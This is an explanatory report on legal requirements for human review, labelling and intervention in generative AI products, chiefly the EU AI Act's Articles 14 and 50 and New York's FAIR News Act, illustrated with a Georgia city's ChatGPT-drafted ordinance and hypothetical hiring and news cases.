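# Required Human Oversight Steps in Generative AI Products and How They Are Verified

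## What an oversight step is and what a rule about one must settle

An oversight step is the point in a generative AI product's operation at which a person must or can review, approve, change, stop or take over what the AI does. Because some of what these products produce is wrong, lawmakers in the European Union, China, India and several US states have adopted or proposed rules that put a person between the product and the people it affects.

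Assist is a drafting tool that the British government built for its own communications staff. Staff type a request and get back a first draft. It has more than 50 ready-made prompts, according to the Cabinet Office's *Assist* page, and serves a profession of 6,500 people, according to the OECD. Suppose one of them asks it for a public notice saying that a benefits office is moving and that claimants must send their forms to the new address by a certain date.

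Before release, the press officer can check the draft against the official source and correct the date. Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet* (2025) tells staff to fact-check every output against official sources and treat it as a first draft. During a conversation, a person can take over from the AI. Assist talks only with government staff, but if the department put a similar chatbot on its website to answer questions about the move, an employee could step in when a claimant got stuck. After publication, staff can still correct or withdraw the notice, but by then some claimants will have posted their forms to the wrong address.

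Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia, found its problems at that late stage. Steven Hsieh reported in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) that the city manager, Lee Spell, took another county's proposed rules for data centres and asked ChatGPT to turn them into a Kingsland ordinance. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3-0 in March 2026, and one member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had done it. Within two months the city was considering a 90-day suspension. According to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), staff had gone back over the ordinance carefully after the vote and decided that it needed more work, including on how it fitted the zoning rules. The city manager apologised. Some of the doubts concerned procedure before the vote, so the problems may not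 have come from ChatGPT.

### Developer, deployer and user

A rule must make clear who has to follow it. The developer is the company that makes an AI product and puts it on the market, the deployer is the organisation that uses the product in its own work, and the user is the person who types the request and reads the answer. EU law calls the developer the "provider", and the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* text also covers public authorities, including one that commissions a system and runs it under its own name. By that definition, the British government is both the developer and the deployer of Assist.

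In Kingsland, the roles fall to OpenAI, the city and Spell, though the city did little to actively deploy ChatGPT. Spell used a free account, and Kingsland had no documented AI policy, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026).

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes clear that an employee who works under an employer's instructions is not a separate deployer in EU law. The organisation therefore has the legal duty, even when an employee does the reading.

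The developer of a generative AI model may not know how it will be used. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, point out that the maker of a single-purpose system often builds it with the customer and knows its purpose. The maker of a general model cannot foresee many of its uses, and other firms may adapt the model before it reaches a deployer. For example, OpenAI could hardly have foreseen the need for an oversight step specific to Georgia zoning law.

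### Review, labelling and the ability to intervene

Legislators use "human oversight" loosely, so it helps to separate three kinds of rule. A review rule requires a person to examine the output before anyone uses or publishes it. A labelling rule requires the deployer to tell the public that AI made the content, but does not require anyone to read it first. An intervention rule requires that a person be able to step in, but not that they do so in every case.

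Some EU rules combine these. Since 2 August 2026, deployers have had to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, which include public administration and services. The European Commission explains that the duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control. A department in an EU country could thus publish the notice about the benefits office unread, with a label, or have someone review it properly, take responsibility for it and leave the label off. Review is therefore a way to avoid labelling rather than a separate duty. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, by contrast, contains an intervention rule, which will require developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can override an output or stop the system. A developer can comply even if no one ever uses these controls.

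If the notice goes out with the wrong deadline, that error alone does not break any of the three rules. The department has broken a review rule only if nobody examined the draft, a labelling rule only if the label is missing, and an intervention rule only if the press officer could not have changed the text.

### Six things a rule must settle

The Florida League of Cities' *How Cities Can Communicate Clearly and Honestly About AI Use* (2026) includes a template statement that any city can adapt for its website or public notices. In it, the city promises that its staff review all AI-generated content before publication. This promise is a useful example because a rule must settle six things before anyone can tell whether a city has followed it.

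1. What triggers the step. The trigger may be every output, every publication, or an event such as a user's request for a person. The reviewer's own suspicion makes a poor trigger. In a US survey, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, found that 11% of those who described their habits checked when a result looked suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they knew. An error that looks fine never sets off such a check.

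2. Who reviews. "City staff" could mean the zoning expert or whoever is free that afternoon. For its labelling exemption, the European Commission expects people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement on the subject.

3. What the reviewer must check. The Commission counts only examination of the substance, and excludes spell-checking and grammar. For the benefits notice the substance is the date, the address and who has to act.

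4. What power the reviewer has. A reviewer may have authority to approve, alter or reject the text, or only to pass on a worry. A press officer who spots the wrong date but cannot hold the notice back has very little.

5. What record remains. An opinion piece, GovInsider's *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, proposes that agencies keep the source material, the AI's unedited draft and the reviewer's corrections. A log entry that someone used AI does not show afterwards which words came from the machine.

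6. Who verifies that the step happens and works. The deployer may check itself, or an auditor or regulator may do it. The methods run from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well the oversight performs, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) sets out.

The Florida sentence settles the trigger and, loosely, the reviewer. It leaves the other four open.

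In Kingsland, Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, but outsiders have only his word for it because there is no record of what he checked. The chat history runs to 1,974 sessions, some of which lasted as little as three minutes before the text went on the council's agenda, according to the AI Governance Institute's summary of the reporting. The council passed one anti-discrimination policy four days after a single prompt produced it, with only the contact details changed. None of this proves that Spell skipped the review, since he could have read the drafts outside the chatbot and found little to change, but the chat log can't show that he reviewed them either.

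### What effective oversight means

A legislature could settle all six points and still end up with a step that catches nothing. The definition of human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is therefore a useful standard for judging rules. It came out of a 2025 seminar and draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" when people use an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

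"Deliberate" means that somebody has to give a named person the job, train them for it and fit it into the organisation. When Gaube and colleagues tested a form for documenting such arrangements on a hiring process, they found two designated overseers and a risk that neither would take responsibility. Adding a second reviewer to a rule therefore does not reliably improve oversight unless the rule also divides the work.

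They distinguish three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before.

- Handover: a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence, as when an employee answers a claimant whose case the chatbot cannot handle. The person needs to know enough about the situation to pick it up safely.
- Error detection: a person notices that an output is inadequate and decides whether to override it. Success depends on how visible the error is, on what the overseer knows, and on whether the available remedy works.
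- Synergy: a person corrects the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, up to the point where person and AI together do better than either would separately. Synergy also takes in the damage that overseers do themselves, for instance by "correcting" a deadline that was right.

A rule that staff must take over a chatbot conversation is meant to ensure handover. Detecting errors, the purpose of requiring someone to review text before publication, is harder, and a reviewer can complete every required step and still miss them.

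One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when the output is wrong (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*). A reviewer with this bias approves the bad notices along with the good ones, so a complete file of approvals is no evidence that anyone caught an error.

### Why generative products are harder to oversee

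Policymakers developed many of their tools for predictive systems, which produce a score or a classification, such as the risk that a borrower will default. The developer trains such a system on past cases with known outcomes and holds some of those cases back for testing. An evaluator can then measure how often the system is right on its one task. Wang and Barocas argue that this method fails for generative systems, which developers train on broad patterns in data without a particular task in mind. Evaluators have no obvious target to test against, and results on general benchmarks may be a poor guide to performance on a real job.

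The reviewer faces the same difficulty. A credit score is a single output to accept or question, but a public notice has no single correct version. Several different drafts could be acceptable, and another could be wrong only in what it leaves out. The reviewer must also catch hallucinations, which are false or invented content that the product presents as fact. Fluent prose makes this harder because people tend to judge text true when it is easy to read. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites this finding in its case against relying on human review.

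*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, takes the argument further by comparing narrow tools with general-purpose products. An officer using a narrow tool only has to check whether the result makes sense in a context the officer knows, not how the machine works. A general-purpose product performs the analysis itself. To find a mistake, the officer must either already know the correct analysis or work it out from scratch, which is the job the force bought the product to do. On this view, an organisation gets the promised automation only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

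That holds best for analysis, where no answer exists until somebody produces one, and less well for the benefits notice. Looking up one date and one address takes less time than writing the page, so the press officer can check properly and still save time. This advantage shrinks as documents get longer and their sources harder to find, and it may be small for an ordinance of many sections adapted from another county's rules.

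A growing volume of material can use up the remaining time for review. Among authors of more than two million preprints (research papers that scientists post before formal review), those who began using large language models raised their output by between 23.7% and 89.3%, depending on field and background, according to figures in *Flow-by-Flow*. The paper argues that review becomes nominal once material persistently exceeds the capacity to read it. The argument assumes that outsiders can submit as much as they like with little effort, as they can to scientific journals. A press office decides how many notices it issues, but it can still issue more than it has time to review. The British government built Assist because its communicators were short of time, and if a manager uses all the time saved to produce more notices, none of it is left for reading them.

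Often, too, the only reviewer is the user, who wants the notice finished but is also supposed to look for reasons why it is not. Chatbot companies disclose that their products make mistakes and advise people to check important information. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls on users, who have almost none of the tools they need.

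Kelley and colleagues, a team from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking AI output, 75% said they did it at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. These self-reports may well overstate how often people check, and it would take an experiment to find out how many errors the checking catches. Some of those who did not check trusted the product. Others thought that checking defeated the product's purpose: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." When the researchers showed respondents sample messages, people preferred reminders to verify results over warnings that AI makes mistakes, and some wanted to know specifically how to verify them.

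## The duty to design oversight into the product

When users must do nearly all the checking but lack the tools for it, a legislature can require developers to supply those tools. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which are mostly products for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The duty does not apply yet, and it will probably not cover most generative products.

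This duty will probably cover a tool that reads job applications and writes the recruiter a half-page summary of each applicant. Suppose an applicant for a warehouse job mentions a forklift licence on the third page of a CV, and the summary leaves it out. The recruiter, who needs a forklift driver, turns the applicant down.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 has five paragraphs in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires developers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The purpose, given in paragraph 2, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers must consider both proper use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting applicants based on the summary without opening any CVs.

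Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer can build them into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The maker of the summary tool could display the CV next to the summary, or tell recruiters in the manual to open the CV. Paragraph 3 gives neither option priority, although they are unlikely to work equally well.

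Paragraph 4 lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when it goes wrong. The recruiter should know, for instance, if the tool tends to drop details from long CVs.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A recruiter might take a summary's silence about a licence as proof that the applicant has none.
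4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in the system's operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure so that it halts in a safe state. For the summary tool, that could mean that every application goes back to the recruiter without a summary and nobody drops out of the queue.

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest of these to turn into a product feature. A banner warning recruiters about the bias would arguably satisfy the wording even if nobody read it.

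Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is the only part of the article that requires review rather than just the ability to intervene. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the two-person check does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

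### The manual and the staff

Under the European Commission's *Article 13* text, the developer's instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, including any technical features that help the deployer interpret the output. They must also give the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. For example, the developer must say so in the instructions if it knows that the summary tool does badly on long CVs.

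The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets out the deployer's duties. An employer that uses the tool must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the developer or distributor and the regulator. The Austrian regulator RTR describes the same division of labour in *Deployer obligations*, with the developer providing the oversight tools and the deployer providing the people.

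The division is less clear in practice because Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the developer's oversight measures. If the manual tells recruiters to spend five minutes on each applicant, an employer could argue that staffing is its own decision. Proving oversight is also a problem. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that teams often cite an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who reports to whom, but it is little evidence that the recruiter has been trained or can overrule the tool.

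### Which generative products count as high-risk

Classification depends mainly on the developer's intended use for the product. Annex III to the AI Act exhaustively lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration. A separate rule covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the list. They are not binding and could still change. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

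Under the draft, a developer cannot take a product out of the high-risk category simply by adding a human reviewer, because the reviewer does not change what the product is for. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that runs background checks on job applicants. A person formally reviews the results, but the tool's risk ratings heavily influence who advances, so the Commission treats the tool as high-risk.

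A developer can still decide for itself that a listed product is exempt if the product performs only a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment without making one. For generative products, a small difference in function can determine whether the exemption applies. According to the European Commission, a tool that turns a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications into a job description is exempt, but the same tool is high-risk if it determines which qualifications the job needs.

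The applicant summaries fall on the high-risk side of that line, or very near it. Software that only displays an unaltered employment history may not be high-risk. But the draft interprets evaluation broadly, to include qualitative judgements about a candidate's suitability, so a summary that describes someone as short of warehouse experience would count. Even a summary without such judgements determines what the recruiter sees, as the missing forklift licence shows. The exemptions also do not apply if a system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. A cautious developer would assume that Article 14 applies. Splitting the product into a summariser and a separate ranking module would not change this, because the Commission would assess the combination as one system.

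A general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk rules because its developer does not intend it for any of the listed uses, though Article 50 still requires it to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Under the draft guidelines, however, if a developer presents its product as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will deem the product's purpose to include them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed products are high-risk, and observes that many developers advertise theirs for recruitment and human resources. If the final guidelines keep this passage, a chatbot's legal status will depend a good deal on how its developer advertises it.

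### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed all of these duties. For the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, Articles 13, 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus cites delays in technical standards and setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of Article 14, which has no amendment marks in the consolidated text.

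If the summary tool goes on sale before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly after that date. Until such a change, the developer can keep selling the same type and model to new customers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Generative products change often, and a firm that replaces the underlying language model may well lose this exemption. Still, the rule gives developers a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, including any weaknesses in human oversight.

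The Omnibus also weakened the AI Act's general duty on staff training. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, but an employer that buys the summary tool today has only the weaker duty to meet.

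### What the Spanish supervisor wants developers to build

The phrase "effectively oversee" gives engineers little guidance on what to build. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a guide that translates Article 14 into product features and documents. The guide is not binding, and AESIA intends to update it to reflect the Omnibus and the European standards, which were still in preparation when the guide was published.

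AESIA wants an interface that non-technical staff can use, with explanations in language suited to each group. In its example of a system that proposes welfare payments, the responsible officials, the technicians and the families who apply each get a different kind of explanation. The system also needs an immediate off switch, and it should record both what it proposed and what the person did. In the forklift case, this record would show whether the recruiter corrected the summary or accepted it unchanged.

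The most unusual feature is a "forced error" mode, which makes the system produce some wrong outputs to test whether its overseers notice. The welfare system might propose an amount that does not fit a family's income, and the official would have to mark it as wrong and enter the right range. AESIA wants developers to restrict this mode to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake. Deployers would use it before launch and when training overseers.

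AESIA generally recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even when volumes are high. It cautions against relying on later review because some harm is difficult to reverse. Article 14 contains no such general rule, so a developer that follows the guide would in effect have to support review of every case rather than only allow intervention.

The guide ends with a list of 32 documents. The developer writes 20 of them, the deployer writes 11, and they share one on biometric identification. Most are manuals, requirements and descriptions of procedures. The developer has to document how the forced error mode works, but the list includes no report on how many of the errors people caught.

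### A specification for the applicant summaries

The six questions that any oversight rule must settle can serve as a specification for the summary tool. The table separates features that only the developer can build from steps it can merely tell the employer to take. Article 14 does not name these features, and another developer might reasonably choose different ones.

| Question | Specification | Developer has to code | Developer can only instruct |
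|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the step? | Every summary, before the recruiter rejects or invites anyone | A block on recording a decision until the recruiter opens the application | Reading the application as well as opening it |
| Who reviews? | A named recruiter who knows the job | Individual log-ins | The choice of recruiter, and the training |
| What must they check? | Errors and omissions that matter for the job | A link from each statement to its place in the CV, and a list of passages that the summary did not use | Comparing the CV with the job's requirements |
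| What power do they have? | To correct or discard a summary, or stop the tool | Edit, discard and stop controls | Management's acceptance of the resulting delays |
| What record remains? | The AI's draft, the recruiter's changes, the decision and the name | An automatic log | Keeping the log for at least six months |
| Who verifies it? | The employer, through tests with planted omissions | A forced error mode | Running the tests and acting on poor results |

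The list of unused passages matters most for omissions like the forklift licence. Links from the summary to the CV help a recruiter check what the summary contains, but they don't show what it leaves out. The drawback is that a long CV will produce a long list, and reading all of it saves little effort compared with reading the CV.

The documentation template by Gaube and colleagues is broader. It starts with the task, which here is to decide whom to interview. It then describes the AI system, which summarises applications without scoring them and is known to drop details from long CVs. The human is a recruiter who may ignore the summary, and the organisation is a personnel department that wants to fill posts quickly. The template then records who oversees this arrangement at three levels: in real time, across many cases, and for compliance with the law.

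| Part of the template | Recruiter, in real time | Developer's engineer, across many cases | Employer's compliance officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight task | Catch errors in one summary | Catch errors that recur | Catch unlawful discrimination |
| Technology | Source links, list of unused passages | Logs of corrections by type of CV | Reports from the recruiter and engineer |
| Personnel | Knows the job; can discard a summary | Knows the tool; can alter or withdraw it | Knows employment law; can suspend use |
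| Organisation | Reports repeated errors to both colleagues | Warns employers about faults | Tells both colleagues about legal concerns |
| Monitor | Each summary | Monthly totals | Each report, plus a regular sample |
| Assess risk | Could the error change the decision? | Do omissions cluster in certain CVs? | Does the pattern disadvantage a group? |
| Decide and intervene | Correct, discard or accept | Repair, warn or withdraw | Permit, restrict or suspend |

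Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for a different hiring tool, which transcribes recorded interviews and gives each applicant a fit score from 0 to 100. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for people whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores. The hiring manager therefore gets a warning tool that monitors audio quality and transcription errors. The summary tool has no comparable warning signal, because a summary that leaves out a licence reads as smoothly as one that includes it.

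Filling in the second and third columns also shows that the developer depends on employers to detect some errors, which the six questions don't cover. If the tool regularly omits qualifications from foreign CVs, each recruiter may see one or two cases and dismiss them. Only somebody who can compare corrections across employers will see the pattern. That person probably works for the developer, but the employers hold the logs. The developer can build a reporting channel, but it needs the employers' cooperation and a lawful way to share applicants' data.

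### When one company makes the model and another builds the product

Many firms that sell such tools buy access to a language model from a company such as OpenAI or Google and build the instructions and interface around it. The firm that sells the finished tool is then legally the developer and has to comply with Article 14. It may not be able to find out why the model left out the licence, and a model update could invalidate its test results. The model maker knows more about the model but has no contact with the recruiter.

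A company takes on the developer's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for designing the oversight.

The European Union's Omnibus specifies what help the original developer must give in these cases. The developer must provide sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. It can now be fined for refusing. But it is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Developers also benefit under the draft guidelines if they consistently exclude high-risk uses, so model makers have two reasons to forbid them.

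Another provision, which is harder to avoid, requires the firm that sells a high-risk product and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the seller needs to comply. The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. For the summary tool, a useful agreement would require notice before the model changes and data on how often it omits details from long documents. A small recruitment firm may not be able to get all of these terms from a very large supplier.

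The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes instead that model makers require the firms that build on their models to provide content moderation and tools for reporting problems. A model maker can cut off a customer faster than a regulator can investigate one, but it would have to enforce these requirements against its own paying customers. Reporting tools also would not have helped the warehouse applicant, who never saw the summary.

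### Proposals and duties outside the EU

In 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework for AI legislation, a short set of principles rather than a bill. It called for notice when companies use AI to make adverse decisions and for a right to human review. With that right, the rejected applicant could ask a person to look at the application again, and that person would presumably find the licence. Article 26 of the AI Act gives the applicant notice but no right to human review. A right to review only helps people who suspect an error and ask. Article 14 is supposed to help the recruiter catch the omission before anybody has to complain.

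South Korea's AI Basic Act, like the EU's law, places the duty on companies. Providers of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions, must arrange for human management and supervision of the system, as well as manage risks and take measures to protect users. The Act has no counterpart to the EU's five abilities, so Korean developers have more freedom to decide what supervision means. It took effect on 22 January 2026, much earlier than the EU's duty, but the government announced beforehand that it would hold off on fines for at least the first year. Enforcement has therefore not yet tested either oversight duty much.

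### Does Article 14 require oversight to work?

Even if a developer coded every feature in the specification, supplied a complete manual and sold the tool to an employer with trained recruiters, the applicant could still lose the job over the missing licence. Critics can therefore object that Article 14 requires oversight to be possible but not to succeed.

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act covers what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. The Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires two checks but cannot ensure that either is correct. Article 13 requires the developer to state how accurate the system is but not its reviewers' catch rate, the share of the system's errors that they find and correct. A tool could be 95% accurate with reviewers who catch almost none of its errors, and the manual would have to report only the 95%.

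The best reply relies on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1. If competent recruiters use the tool as instructed, with a reasonable workload, and still miss most of the omissions that a tester has planted, a regulator could argue that people cannot effectively oversee the product, whatever controls it has. On that reading, the developer must show that ordinary overseers can find a fair share of the mistakes, though it need not prevent every one. Article 14 sets no minimum share, so a regulator would have to choose one and defend it in court.

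It is also fair not to demand success from the developer alone, because the employer controls the reviewers' targets and workload. Gaube and colleagues point out that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and in their hiring example, problems may go unnoticed because there are many applicants and little time. If the developer had to guarantee the result, it would be answering for staffing decisions that it cannot see or change. Article 26 requires the employer to give overseers the necessary support, which could well include time, but it sets no minimum.

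The objection is largely right about the text, and a guarantee of success would be the wrong remedy. A more modest change would require developers to measure the catch rate under a stated workload and publish it in the instructions for use, next to the accuracy figure. An employer that gives its recruiters half as much time per applicant would then know that the published rate no longer applies.

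## Human review before AI-generated text is published

The EU AI Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027, but its labelling rule for AI-generated text on matters of public interest, Article 50(4), already applies. A deployer can leave the label off if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

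Suppose a local news site in an EU country uses a chatbot to turn a water company's published 40-page report on the town's twelve drinking-water wells into an article. According to the draft, all twelve wells are within the legal nitrate limit of 50 milligrams per litre, but a table near the end of the report lists one at 61.

The site could publish this draft without anyone reading it or correcting the wrong figure, and still comply with Article 50(4) by labelling it as AI-generated. It could do the same with every article and be as compliant as a site that employs fact-checkers.

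### Which texts the rule covers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) set three conditions for a text to be in scope. The text must be published, meaning that a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they pay. Its purpose must be to inform, by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. It must also concern a matter of public interest, such as politics, public services, health, the environment or consumer safety.

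These conditions apply well beyond newspapers. The Commission's examples include a lifestyle site's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease, a listed company's reports to investors, and a weather institute's storm warning on social media. The conditions also cover a newspaper's AI-generated summary of a journalist's article. They do not cover fantasy novels, or advertising that makes no claims about matters like health or safety.

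A news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user also falls outside Article 50(4), because nobody else can see it and so it isn't published. Even if a thousand residents each ask a chatbot about the wells, the article doesn't require anyone to review or label the answers. The chatbot's developer must still add machine-readable marks to its output.

Law enforcement has a separate exception. Where the law authorises it, a police force can publish an AI-generated warning about a terrorist threat without a label or a review, although an error in such a warning could do more harm than one in most news articles.

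### What counts as review

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. It is also unclear whether they have been formally adopted. The text of 20 July 2026 is an annex to a document approving "the content of the draft Communication", which may not amount to adopting it. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* describes the guidelines as final and adopted. Regulators will probably rely on the text either way.

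A publisher can meet the first condition for the exception through either human review or editorial control. Human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text. The Commission treats checking the facts as the minimum. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses that authority in practice. Those grounds include the accuracy of the information and the trustworthiness of the sources.

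Besides spell-checking, the Commission excludes editorial policies that exist only on paper, quick approval by an editor who has not really engaged with the text, and automated review. If the news site had a second AI compare the draft with the water company's report, that AI might find the well at 61 milligrams, perhaps more reliably than a tired editor would. The article would still need a label unless a person had also examined its substance, because the exception depends on human involvement rather than accuracy.

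If someone uses AI to modify, supplement or reformulate a text after the editor has signed it off, the Commission treats the result as AI-generated, and any substantive change by AI voids the exception. A publisher could easily lose the exception this way if its software automatically adds summaries or translations at the last stage. An AI translation needs its own review even if a person wrote the original article.

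The second condition is that a person or organisation holds ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission wants the public to be able to find that party's identity and contact details easily. The details can identify a company, a named person or a function, such as the editor-in-chief. A website can put them in its terms and conditions, even though the Commission does not accept the AI label there because people often do not read the terms.

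The guidelines set no minimum review time, number of facts to check or form of record. News organisations can rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards without creating a second set of paperwork. This flexibility also makes the test hard for outsiders to apply, because a newsroom can follow a sound procedure closely on one article and barely at all on the next.

### One article in three versions

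In the first version, nobody at the news site reads the chatbot's draft. The article concerns public health and is open to everyone, so the site must label it as AI-generated. Readers must be able to notice and understand the label when they first see the article, so in practice it goes at the top. The label at least gives a resident who draws water from the bad well a reason to look at the company's report.

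In the second version, an editor skims the draft for two minutes, fixes two misspellings and approves it. The site's publishing software then has an AI shorten the article and add a one-line summary saying that all wells are safe. This version needs a label for two separate reasons. The editor never examined the substance, and the AI changed the text after approval. Even an editor who had reviewed the draft carefully would have had to check the shortened article before it could be published without a label. If the AI had only moved a comma after approval, that would probably not matter, because the Commission is concerned with substantive changes.

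In the third version, the editor opens the report, compares each figure with the tables and finds the well at 61. The editor then calls the water company, rewrites the opening paragraph and approves the final text, and no AI changes it after that. The site's legal notice gives the publisher's name and an address. Readers learn about the well, and the text needs no label.

But the editor could do nearly all of this and still miss the table. Someone who knows the subject and checks the article against the report's main text has deliberately examined its substance and checked facts, so the exception would probably apply and the site would publish the wrong figure with no label. Residents would then be worse off than with the first version, which has the same error but also a warning.

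### The Code of Practice

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies meet these duties, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is for developers that must mark AI output and deployers that must label it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so a deployer can sign it and use it to demonstrate compliance.

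Under the guidelines, a deployer can also rely on the review exception by following the Code to show that its texts went through human review or editorial control. The European Commission considers this especially useful for deployers outside the media. A town council or listed company that publishes AI-generated text may not have an editor-in-chief or professional rules to point to, as a newspaper does.

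Publishers do not have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show by other means that they comply. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. Regulators will probably ask them for more detail. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the benefit of the Code for that section.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is the lower of the two, so a local news site with a turnover of €400,000 could be fined at most €12,000.

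### New York's FAIR News Act

New York lawmakers first proposed a stricter rule that would require both a review and a label. State senator Patricia Fahy introduced the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act (FAIR News Act) in July 2025. In August, Assembly member Nily Rozic introduced the New York State Assembly's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in news act* (2025), which contained the same review requirement.

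The first New York State Senate version of the bill required a "human worker" to review, before publication, any news content that generative AI had created "in whole or in material part". The worker needed the authority to approve, deny or modify the content. In a February 2026 press release on the New York State Senate website, the sponsors described the reviewer as a human employee with editorial control. The bill did not use that phrase, and it would have accepted a reviewer who was not an editor, such as a junior producer with the power to stop a story. It also did not specify what the reviewer had to check.

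The bill's wording also left a possible loophole. It required the worker to review content before a news organisation could publish it "with the disclosure", meaning the AI label, but it required no label on content eligible for copyright registration. A publisher could have argued that such content needed no review either.

The review duty was part of a package of worker protections. The package would have required news organisations to disclose their use of generative AI to staff, and barred them from training AI on a journalist's work without consent and a chance to bargain over pay. It would also have prohibited dismissals or shorter hours resulting from the use of AI.

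None of this remained in the amended New York State Senate text of 28 May 2026, which kept only the label and an unused definition of automated tools for employment decisions. A second amendment on 1 June removed the definition and gave the state's attorney general the power to enforce the label. The Senate passed the bill on 4 June and the Assembly on 5 June, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*. The votes were 53-7 and 130-1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026).

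The final text of the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) requires news content that generative AI "substantially" created to carry a conspicuous label at the top, or a spoken one at the start of audio. It keeps the exemption for content eligible for copyright registration. A court can impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

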